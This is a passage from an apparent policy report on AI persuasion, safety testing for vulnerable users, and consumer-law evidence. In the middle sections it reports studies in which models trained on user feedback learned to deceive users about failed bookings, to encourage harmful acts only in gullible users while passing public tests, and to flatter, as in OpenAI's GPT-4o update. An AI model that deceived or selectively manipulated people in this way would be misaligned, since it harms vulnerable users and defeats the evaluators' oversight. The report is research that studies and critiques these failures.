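The report gives no numerical value for those thresholds, so outsiders cannot check how close to a threshold counts as "near". The commentator thezvi complained in *Gemini 3* that the report withholds key information or makes it hard to understand. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the 2026 framework, frontierrisk also objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

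Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has defined this tier for risks from weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misaligned models, but not yet for manipulation. The framework would therefore not track the harm from a model that led some customers to buy insurance they didn't want, unless the total harm became severe.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the tracked categories, and the company chose to deal with it through rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Under that version, no level of persuasive power triggers special safeguards.

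In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps them comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must assess large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Code, like the Act, defines such manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They used a broader definition in their own tests, partly because they could not ethically cause participants significant harm, and partly because small harms to many people may add up. The Code's description of the risk mentions personalised targeting, but the Code sets no numerical limit on persuasion and leaves companies to define what level of risk they accept.

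Developers are giving manipulation more attention. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it covers. The manipulation chapter in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to about fourteen pages, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes independent outside testing.

### The reference person in a safety test

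A safety test needs a reference person, as a court does, but developers seldom choose one explicitly. In the Gemini 3 Pro test, the reference person was in effect the average British participant on Prolific. The model had a goal and a list of techniques but, as far as Google describes the set-up, no profile of the person it was talking to. The larger study used the same kind of model with participants from three countries.

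This reference person has one advantage over the average consumer because it is based on how real people behave, including careless ones. In a test with imaginary money, more than 60% of the investors who initially favored another fund moved most of their money to the one a chatbot recommended. A judge, who presumes that the average consumer is reasonably careful, might have assumed that a careful investor would not do this.

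Both standards work poorly for a system that adapts to its user. The judge imagines the average consumer reading Anna's message, which the chatbot might never have sent to that person. The tester avoids this problem by letting the model write to each participant, but leaves out the information that would make it write differently to Anna than to Ben. The lender's chatbot has Anna's application, her earlier answers and a record of what worked on similar customers. It also has training from the lender that the developer of the underlying model never sees. Google's threshold applies to Google's models, so a product that another company builds on one of them does not go through the test again.

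The choice of reference person is easier to see when participants are simulated. To produce more conversations, Akbulut and colleagues had language models play the users, with four profiles that combined high or low expertise with high or low resistance. The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to these simulated users. This was more than twice the rate with real people, so the simulated users were not a good substitute for them.

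Google's critical level is better suited to uneven effects than the test that informs it. Expected harm is the sum, over everyone affected, of the size of each person's possible harm multiplied by its probability. If a model has ten million users and seriously harms one in a thousand, the total includes serious harm to 10,000 people, even though the typical user is fine. A trial in which 421 people talk to the model would probably not include anyone who would be seriously harmed.

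### Testing for uneven effects

A developer could test the model with the kind of information it will have when people use it. Volunteers would share their shopping history or past conversations, and the model would receive this information before trying to persuade them. Google DeepMind's five-day trial, in which one version of the model remembered earlier conversations, shows that it is practical to test a model with that kind of memory.

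Measuring what the profile adds would be expensive because it would take many participants. When the outcome is a score instead of a yes or no, the rule of thumb for sample sizes becomes n = 16s²/δ², where n is the number of people per group, s is the standard deviation (the spread of the scores), and δ is the effect to be detected. If s is 25 points, detecting the 8.5-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found for untailored political conversations takes about 140 people per group. Detecting the additional 0.43 points from tailoring takes about 54,000.

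But a safety tester does not have to separate the two, because a release decision depends on how persuasive the whole system is. The developer can give the model the profile and compare it with the usual baseline, which needs no more people than before. Privacy and realism remain problems. People who agree to hand over their data may be more trusting than those who refuse, and a developer can't anticipate every database that its business customers will connect to the model.

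Testing a model without giving it user profiles is a reasonable first screen. If the model is already too persuasive with people it knows nothing about, testers can find that out without collecting personal data. A pass is less informative, because it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if it had information about its users.

Developers could also report the share of people whose beliefs changed a great deal, alongside the average change. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is useful. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, language models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower average belief, and Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth. However, arguing against the conspiracy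 produced more large changes in belief. That difference is reassuring, but a tester who looked only at averages would miss it, and could miss a worrying difference in the same way.

A developer that has already recorded scores before and after, as Google DeepMind did, can report large changes with almost no extra work. Measuring them precisely is harder. Some people in any control group will also change their answers a lot, through carelessness or second thoughts, so only the excess over the control group can be attributed to the model. If 1% of the control group and 2% of the model's group make a large change, detecting the difference takes about 2,400 people per group, far more than Google recruited for Gemini 3 Pro. The developer should also decide in advance what counts as large, since it could otherwise pick the cutoff that makes its model look best. The average change needs no cutoff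 and uses every participant's answer, so it is better for comparing one version of a model with the next.

Developers could begin testing susceptible groups with data they already have. Akbulut and colleagues could compare investors with high and low financial literacy without recruiting anyone new, though the comparison would be less precise than the overall result. If it suggested a difference, they could then recruit more people with little financial knowledge. This can be cheap when testers know whom to look for, as in the earlier example of an opening that strongly affected only 2% of customers.

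It would be unethical for a developer to test whether its model can exploit gamblers by letting it exploit them. Google DeepMind limited the risk with invented products, small sums, an ethics committee and a debriefing that ended with a compulsory quiz. For more vulnerable participants, a tester could also have someone watch the conversation and stop it if necessary, then check on the participants later. But every safeguard makes the test less like real life, and someone with a gambling problem may react quite differently when the stake is a dollar of the researcher's money. It also makes sense to test a model on a general sample first, because it would be hard to justify exposing susceptible people to it before anyone knows how it affects others. If the developer then reports only the average for gamblers, the report again leaves out the effect on the least resistant gambler.

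The last gap is in how long the tests run. Google's critical level refers to changes "over the course of interactions", but each of its published tests consists of one conversation. A developer could follow participants for weeks to see whether the effects last and to let a model with memory draw on earlier conversations, but many participants would drop out. If 10% left every week, 43% would remain after eight weeks, and they might be the ones who liked the model most. Eight weeks is also a long delay for a company that releases several models a year, and the model might no longer be on sale by the end of a longer study.

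Release decisions are therefore likely to remain based on a single conversation. Longer studies could continue after release with volunteers who use the product anyway. Google says it may update its risk assessments based on what it learns from monitoring released models, though it does not promise to.

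## Safety tests that miss harm to a minority of users

Before releasing a model, developers test how persuasive it is and whether it flatters its users, gives dangerous advice or responds badly to people in distress. Most of these tests produce one score for all users, so a model can score well while seriously harming a few of them. Training can even favour models that do this. If a model is rewarded for users' approval, and some users approve of being manipulated, it gets the most reward by manipulating only those users.

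### A model that manipulated 2% of its users

Developers use reinforcement learning to refine a language model by rewarding the responses they want more of. The reward often depends on ratings by paid reviewers, but it can also depend on whether ordinary users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from such user feedback.

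They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, in conversations with users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it further on the conversations that had drawn especially good or bad reactions. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking software failed without their knowledge. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do things like take drugs or steal, and gave it a thumbs-up if it encouraged them, which it learned to do.

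Williams and colleagues first trained a model with simulated therapy users who all rewarded encouragement. They considered this unrealistic, so they made most users independent people who rewarded sound advice. The rest still rewarded encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were in this group, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible.

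A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 98% of users prefer sound advice, 2% prefer encouragement, and each user approves only of the kind of response they prefer. A model that gives everyone the same kind of response can win the approval of at most 98% of users, so only a model that treats the two groups differently can win 100%.

Williams and colleagues then ran public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree too readily. Even models whose training users were all manipulable often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of the training users were manipulable, the differences disappeared. The test questions probably never trigger the harmful behaviour because they don't resemble messages from a dependent therapy patient. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour built into a model by an attacker that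 appears only in response to a particular signal. In their experiment, the signal was the user's character, and the behaviour came from training without an attacker.

The remedies tested had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. A developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model began talking users out of making one.

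Reading a model's conversations with the kinds of users who appeared in its training is more likely to reveal the behaviour than running a public test. But only the developer has those conversations, so an outside tester or regulator would have to guess which users to imitate.

### When the model cannot tell users apart

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) reproduced this targeting with a different model, but only when the model could detect what each user wanted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users who discussed emotional problems. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from 0% to 50%. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged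 half the posters to be at fault.

When users did not tell the model during training that they wanted validation, it became more lenient with everyone. Before training, it told 34% of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. This share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the proportion of training users who wanted validation. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as the share rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points among those who made no request.

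When the model was given each user's goal during training, it learned to treat users differently based on that goal. It cleared at least 96% of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. This targeting did not appear in the one run where a label marked the user's type without explaining it, although that run differed in other ways too. Targeting may therefore require a cue that the model can interpret. A shopping assistant with access to purchase histories and customers' messages has many such cues.

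Standard tests for sycophancy and empathy also missed the general leniency. An average could have revealed it because it affected everybody, but the tests measured other things. One test usually counted a warm reply as validating even if the reply also told the poster what they had done wrong.

Sycophancy has sources other than user feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it through every training stage of several fully open models and finds that it arises mainly in the early stages, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result. Their model already cleared a third of at-fault posters before they trained it, and it became more lenient only when its training users included validation-seekers. A company that stopped using thumbs-up data would avoid that increase but keep the sycophancy its model already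 had.

### What simulated users cannot show

Williams and colleagues decided which of their users were manipulable and what those users would reward, so their experiment shows what a model can learn if such people exist and reveal themselves. It does not show how many real people are manipulable or how they would react. Williams and colleagues reply that the argument needs only a small minority of such people, which is plausible. They did not train on real people because repeated rounds would have been costly and encouraging real people to harm themselves could have been unethical.

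Simulated users also differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models that played users in the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too similarly to one another, rarely showed realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

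A simulated population therefore tends to leave out the unusual people whom a test for uneven harm needs most. It is hard to tell which way this biases the manipulation experiments. Simulated users who approve too easily could make manipulation look more rewarding than it is. But they have no debts, sleepless nights or months of attachment to a chatbot, so they could make some real people look less manipulable than they are.

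Meta has trained a model on the heart emojis, or "Love" reactions, that users attach to its chatbot's replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then rewarded a chatbot for writing such replies, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Real users randomly received one of three versions. The version with the strongest reward for hearts got 28% more hearts than the version without that reward.

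People send a heart in response to only about 0.1% of replies, so an increase of 28% is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 replies. The hearts were concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, including those in which people bonded with the AI. Hearts from a small, untypical share of conversations therefore changed how the chatbot talked to everyone. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, and when the reward was too strong, it began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Its helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat. The predictor also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot turns them down.

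This confirms that real reactions can push a model towards pleasing people in ways that make it somewhat less safe, but a count of heart reactions cannot show whether the model learns to find and exploit susceptible individuals.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly agreeable update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users after tests based partly on users' approval had gone well. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

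Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran it through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people use the product. It had no release test for sycophancy, and its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem, as some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and released the update.

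OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, combined to make the model too agreeable. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

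A larger A/B test might not have helped, because a harmed user's approval may count in the model's favour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that talking to a sycophantic model made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict, less willing to repair it, and more trusting of the model. If such users approve of replies that worsen a conflict, the worse model will score higher in a test based on approval, however many people take part.

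OpenAI published neither the results of the A/B test nor a count of serious cases, so it is unclear how many people the update harmed. Many users may have found the flattery merely irritating. But the company mentioned risks involving mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, which would probably have affected mainly a minority. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

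OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. These changes would probably prevent a repeat of the April release, because that model's sycophancy was noticeable in ordinary conversations. Hands-on testing is less likely to expose a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which behaved well towards independent people. Such a model would presumably classify a company's expert testers as independent.

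### One answer, several users

A model can also harm a minority of users without flattering or manipulating them. Honest advice to exercise strenuously, for example, can be safe for most people but dangerous for someone who has not mentioned a heart condition.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a safety rating changes when the evaluator knows who is asking. They recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or finance to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each described by 14 facts such as income and debt. The researchers then asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions based on what people ask on Reddit. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer twice, once for an unspecified user and once for a particular client, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).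 The table gives the approximate scores.

| Client's vulnerability | Rated without the profile | Health advice, rated with the profile | Financial advice, rated with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Without a profile, the evaluator in effect imagined an average user. Even when answers are rated for individual users, averaging the ratings over everyone can hide harm to a minority. Suppose that, on a scale where 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe", 90% of users had low vulnerability and a score of 5.5, and the other 10% had high vulnerability and a score of 3. The overall average would be 5.25, which is in the safe range.

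The two-point drop is a rough figure. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the AI evaluator against human experts, and an evaluator that has read about someone's illness and debts might give almost any advice a lower score. Still, the drop was similar for all three models and in both fields, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, gave the profile to the model that answers the question. Their test contains 14,000 scenarios, drawn from Reddit posts and synthetic examples, on topics such as health, money and relationships. The profiles have ten fields, including age, economic situation, mental health and history of self-harm. When six models received this information, their average score rose from 2.79 to 4.00 out of 5. Part of this gain was almost guaranteed, because one of the three things the score measures is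 how well an answer fits the user's circumstances, and a model can hardly do well on that without knowing them.

*CASTLE* (2026), a similar test for advice to students, also reports higher safety scores as models receive more of the student's profile. But more information does not always make an answer safer. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes a malicious request about starting fires that an assistant would have refused without memory. Because it remembered the user's interest in hiking, the assistant took the request for a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions.

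*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents U-SafeBench, which tests whether models refuse requests that are harmless from most people but risky from a particular person. Its 157 user profiles consist of medical conditions and criminal records, such as pregnancy or a conviction for arson. The 18 models tested could see the profile but refused only 18.6% of the risky requests on average. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. That rose to 83.5%, with no loss of helpfulness, when the researchers had it first list what it should avoid doing for that user. All of these models are now far out of date.

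U-SafeBench counts only refusal as safe, which is questionable. One of its examples of an unsafe response is helping someone with depression buy margarita ingredients. Many adults with depression would find a refusal insulting, and a shop that turned them away because of their diagnosis might be discriminating against them. A low score on such requests may partly reflect reasonable disagreement about what safety requires.

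Some newer tests focus on one group of users. *GrandGuard* (2026) lists 50 risks that chatbots pose to older people, and *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) contains scenarios about school notices and spending on livestreams. Like the law's targeted-group test, these tests can miss harm to the least sceptical members of the group. *HelpBench* (2026), which tests advice on privacy and security, reports how the worst responses scored as well as overall performance. Models did well overall, but one response in ten scored below 65%, and some of the advice was harmful.

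### How much people tell a chatbot

Users could close part of the gap by describing their situation. Kempermann and colleagues asked regular users of AI models which of the 14 facts they would most likely mention, and asked the professionals which were most relevant to safe advice. On average, the two groups shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones.

Including up to five of these facts in the question raised the scores for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4. Even then, the answers scored about a point lower when the evaluator had the whole profile than when it did not. The experiment may also overestimate what people disclose, because participants ranked the facts, which shows what they would mention first but not whether they would mention anything.

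People with the most sensitive problems may have the most reason to hide them. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts about mental health, quotes users who disguise their situation. One user presents their situation as a story about someone with a made-up name, and sometimes pretends to be that person's therapist. A chatbot that takes the user for a therapist would give advice suitable for one.

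### From a small percentage to a number of people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The shares are tiny, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated how many people they represent among the roughly 800 million who then used ChatGPT each week.

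| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total is somewhere between 1.2 million and about 3 million. OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to measure and that its estimates could change considerably. The figures count people for whom a bad answer could be especially dangerous, but leave out anyone whose conversations did not reveal their distress. They do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress.

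An A/B test would hardly register harm to suicidal users. If 10,000 users tried a new version for a week, about 15 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Even if the new version gave worse answers to all 15 and each changed a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by only 0.15 percentage points.

OpenAI therefore also tests its models on difficult conversations, chosen because models are likely to handle them badly. In more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. For conversations about other severe mental health symptoms, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. These percentages don't measure performance in ordinary use, where such conversations are rare and usually less difficult. They also depend on a standard that experts apply differently, since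 the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Testing hard cases separately is efficient only if the developer knows which cases to collect, as with the 2% of customers who respond to a sales message. OpenAI could use clinicians and its own logs to find cases involving suicide risk, but the lender in the insurance example has no comparable experts who could tell it that one-tap buttons work on tired people like Carla.

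### What a protective system has to know

A chatbot could adjust its protection to each user, as OpenAI's began doing in September 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that ChatGPT would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that applied safety guidelines more consistently. *PSG-Agent* (2025) proposes a filter that sets different safety rules for each user and looks for signs of risk across several conversations.

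Such a system has to draw conclusions about people's health, money or state of mind, and many of these will be wrong. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of all other users. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million incorrectly, so only about one in eight flagged users would show these signs. So many false flags may be acceptable if flagged users only get a more careful answer, but they would be much harder to defend if the system locked accounts or alerted relatives.

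Correct conclusions about a user can also be dangerous. A lender that knows Anna is afraid of losing her job could use this to stop advertising insurance to her or to choose the opening most likely to frighten her. In and colleagues warn that even their test data could help someone train a model to harm people with particular profiles. Even without bad intentions, a company that gives a model a reliable sign of vulnerability and rewards it for approval or sales may teach it to use that sign in the way Williams and colleagues observed. The company could reduce this risk by keeping the distress detector separate from the system that sells and deleting the detector's conclusions when the conversation ends.

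Asking people about themselves is more open than inferring the answers, because they know what they have revealed and can decline to answer. Wu and colleagues built a system that chooses which questions to ask before it gives advice. It asked an average of 2.7 questions and raised safety scores from 2.86 to 3.77. This could work well for someone who wants help with a health problem. But few people would want to answer questions about their mental health before buying shoes, and a shop would be tempted to keep the answers.

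Much of the protection people need does not depend on knowing who is vulnerable. Encouraging a person to steal is wrong whether or not that person is gullible. The therapist model in Williams and colleagues' experiment needed to recognise gullible users only to mistreat them. A booking assistant can likewise tell everyone the truth about a failed booking. Protection conflicts with privacy when the right answer depends on the person, as with medical advice. Even then, the law may favour limiting data collection. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026 to replace the UCPD, would not require traders to collect more data to identify vulnerable consumers.

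Testing raises fewer privacy problems than adapting a live service, because testers can invent their users. They can put the same question to a model using different invented profiles and compare the answers. However, these profiles contain only the traits that testers think of, and a model may respond to others. Real conversations could reveal those other traits, and Kempermann and colleagues suggest getting such conversations from volunteers or through EU rules on access for approved researchers. But people who hide their problems even from a chatbot are unlikely to volunteer.

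## Proving what one person was told and what it changed

Anyone could find out what Gut Springenheide told its customers by buying a pack of its eggs, but Anna's conversation with the lender's chatbot happened once, on her own screen. To challenge the sale, she has to show what the chatbot wrote and how it selected those words for her, then persuade a court that they were likely to change a decision. If thousands of customers want to sue together, they also have to show that one court can decide all their cases at once, even though the chatbot told them different things.

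### Recovering the conversation

Anna might have taken a screenshot. BEUC, the umbrella body of European consumer organisations, accepts in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) that screenshots can prove some obviously unfair designs. But a shopper who takes a screenshot of a notice about high demand cannot check whether the demand is real. Anna's position is worse because what she read was true, and she objects to how the chatbot selected it. Her screenshot would not show the openings it passed over.

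The lender's logs could fill this gap if they include the text of the conversation, the information about Anna that the chatbot received, its instructions, the version of the model, and any scores it gave to alternative openings. An investigator could then rerun the conversation with one detail changed, for example by deleting Anna's remark about redundancies, and see whether the redundancy figures disappear. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the investigator would have to repeat each version many times. The results could show what the chatbot would have written to a slightly different customer, but no log can show what Anna would have done after reading something else.

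Rerunning also requires the old model. BEUC's *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2022) warns that long investigations are likely to examine versions of a service that the company has already withdrawn. Google's interface, for example, changed while the authorities were still investigating consumer groups' complaints about it.

EU law also lets consumer authorities make test purchases under a cover identity. Testers could invent two loan applicants who differ only in whether they mention redundancies, and have each talk to the chatbot fifty times. If the chatbot brings up the redundancy figures in forty conversations with the applicant who mentions redundancies and in two with the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This method is harder to use on a lender, though, because invented people have no credit history and may fail an identity check.

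Rare messages are harder to detect. If the chatbot uses an opening with 1% of customers, and the invented applicants resemble a random sample of all customers, 100 test conversations have a 63% chance of producing that opening at least once. Testers need about 300 for a 95% chance. If the opening depends on a combination of traits that no tester thought of, repeating the same profiles will never reveal it. Even a successful test shows only how the chatbot treats people like Anna, and she would still need a record of what it told her.

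The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep advertising archives. Each entry shows the advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. Entries must stay available until a year after the advertisement last appeared. A researcher could use an archive to discover that the lender had aimed advertisements about job loss at a region with factory closures, or to compare hundreds of AI-written versions of the same advertisement.

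The archive is not allowed to contain personal data about the people who saw an advertisement, so it cannot show which version reached Anna. It also leaves out her chatbot conversation. Its usefulness also depends on how well the platform runs it. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros, partly because its archive was slow to use and lacked basic information such as an advertisement's content and who had paid for it.

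### Surveying people who read different messages

Once the wording is known, a court may want evidence of how people understood it. In American deception cases, this evidence is often a survey. An expert recruits several hundred likely buyers, shows some of them the disputed advertisement and the rest a control version without the disputed element, and asks everyone what they understood the advertisement to say. The control group is needed because some people would misread the advertisement even without that element. If 28% of the first group and 12% of the control group believe that the insurance is compulsory, the expert attributes the difference of 16 percentage points to the disputed element.

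American courts have set no fixed minimum for the share of people who must be misled. In *Firestone* (1973), a case about advertisements for "The Safe Tire", a federal appeals court wrote that it would be hard to overturn an FTC finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public. In *Novartis* (2002), a dispute between makers of heartburn remedies over the name "Night Time Strength", another appeals court accepted 15% as a substantial portion of the audience. A survey with leading questions or the wrong respondents is unreliable even if it finds that a high percentage were misled.

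These percentages are meaningful because every respondent in a group saw the same thing. Even so, a survey of a cross-section of all customers can understate the effect of a targeted message, just as separate trials of the chatbot's openings did. If a message misleads 12% of the worried third of customers and nobody else, the survey will show that it misleads 4% overall. A court would probably consider that too few, even if the lender sends the message only to worried customers.

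In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), the legal scholar Lauren Willis warns that sellers can now divide consumers into many small groups and deceive each in a slightly different way. Ceren Canal Aruoba of the consulting firm BRG expects courts to rely more on consumer surveys as market segments shrink. She may be right, but she has a commercial interest in the prediction because BRG supplies expert evidence for lawsuits, and it promotes her remarks to potential clients in a 2026 piece with the same title. The other experts in the Bloomberg Law article are law professors, and none of them joins her in recommending surveys.

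More surveys will not help if each customer received a unique message. An expert could instead randomly assign respondents to talk to either the chatbot or a version that ignores personal information, then compare the two groups. Respondents would read different words, but everyone in a group would use the same system. The same randomised design captured the full effect of matching openings to customers. The test would require the lender's cooperation or a court order, and respondents would have to supply realistic information about themselves.

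The expert would also have to measure whether people bought the insurance, rather than what they understood about it. Anna, Ben and Carla believed nothing false about the insurance, so testing people's understanding might reveal no problem. Evidence of purchases bears on material distortion, including the requirement in *Compass Banca* that an effect be "duly established", but a higher purchase rate does not by itself prove that anyone's judgement was impaired.

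### Suing as a group

Few people would sue over a small insurance premium. In an American class action, one or a few customers sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, which makes small losses worth pursuing. A judge must first certify the class, which requires that the members' claims raise a common question. If they seek damages, common questions must usually outweigh individual ones.

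*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) made it harder to bring a class action over decisions made individually. About 1.5 million women accused Walmart of discriminating in pay and promotion, but local managers had made most of those decisions at their own discretion. The Supreme Court rejected the class because it found nothing connecting the decisions. The majority defined a common question as one whose answer settles a central issue for every member at once.

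*Mazza v. American Honda* (2012) applied similar reasoning to advertising. Car buyers complained that Honda had not disclosed the limits of a braking system. A federal appeals court set aside the certification of a nationwide class, partly because many members had probably never seen the advertisements, so it could not presume that everyone had relied on them. The court contrasted Honda's limited campaign with the decades of cigarette advertising in a California case, *In re Tobacco II* (2009), where smokers did not have to identify which advertisements had influenced them.

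The chatbot's customers resemble Honda's buyers more than the smokers. A finding on whether the redundancy figures unfairly influenced Anna would not apply to Ben, who never saw them. A judge could create a subclass for each opening if the chatbot had only three. But if it writes a new one for every customer, each subclass has only one member, and the customers lose the savings from suing together.

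Good company records can solve part of this problem. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay 2.5 billion dollars to settle an FTC case over how it signed people up for its Prime subscription. The settlement provided automatic refunds to some customers who had enrolled through particular sequences of screens and rarely used the service. Amazon could identify them because it knew which screens each customer had passed through. But millions of people saw the same screens, so the FTC could challenge the design without examining each conversation.

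A consumer organisation in the EU can ask a court to stop a practice without proving loss, but getting compensation is harder. BEUC notes that in a cross-border case, the court may have to apply different national laws to different consumers. Public authorities can act without assembling a class. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the DFA would also let the European Commission investigate some widespread infringements itself. The authorities and the Commission would still need evidence of what the chatbot did.

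### Making the trader explain

To address the evidence problem, BEUC proposes shifting part of the burden of proof to traders. Once a consumer had presented indications of an unfair practice, the trader would have to prove that the practice was lawful. BEUC wants this to apply especially to unfair personalisation, manipulative design and addictive design. At present, the UCPD lets courts demand evidence from traders only for the accuracy of factual claims, which doesn't help Anna because the redundancy figures were accurate.

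The European Commission asked for views on a narrower version in 2025. Osborne Clarke's *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025) explains that it would apply when consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty obtaining the information they need. The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers a precedent, since it eases the burden of proof when technical complexity makes it excessively hard to show that a product was defective.

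The lender cannot prove that Anna would have bought the insurance after a plain description, because nobody can observe that. If the law required such proof, the lender would lose to any customer with a plausible complaint, even one it had treated fairly, and its right to defend itself would have no practical effect. BEUC goes further in actions for compensation, where it wants courts to presume that the unfair practice caused the harm.

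The shift is much easier to defend if it covers only facts within the trader's control. Micklitz and colleagues, quoted by DSA Observatory (2026), argue that a trader should explain whatever suggests an unfair practice and disclose the relevant evidence. BEUC's 2022 paper similarly proposed that traders produce conclusive evidence of how a practice works, with a presumption against those who fail to. The lender could comply by disclosing what data the chatbot used, what the company trained it to do, and the results of the company's own sales trials. Anna would then no longer lose merely because she could not inspect the software.

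BEUC also proposes a presumption of unfairness that the trader cannot rebut, which is harder to justify. It would apply if a court or authority in the same country had already found the practice illegal in a final decision, or if the EU's network of consumer authorities had done so in a common position. This would save time with a standard sales trick, but two chatbots that look alike may select messages in different ways, and the second company may have had no part in the first case. A presumption that the company could rebut would save much of that time and still give it a hearing.

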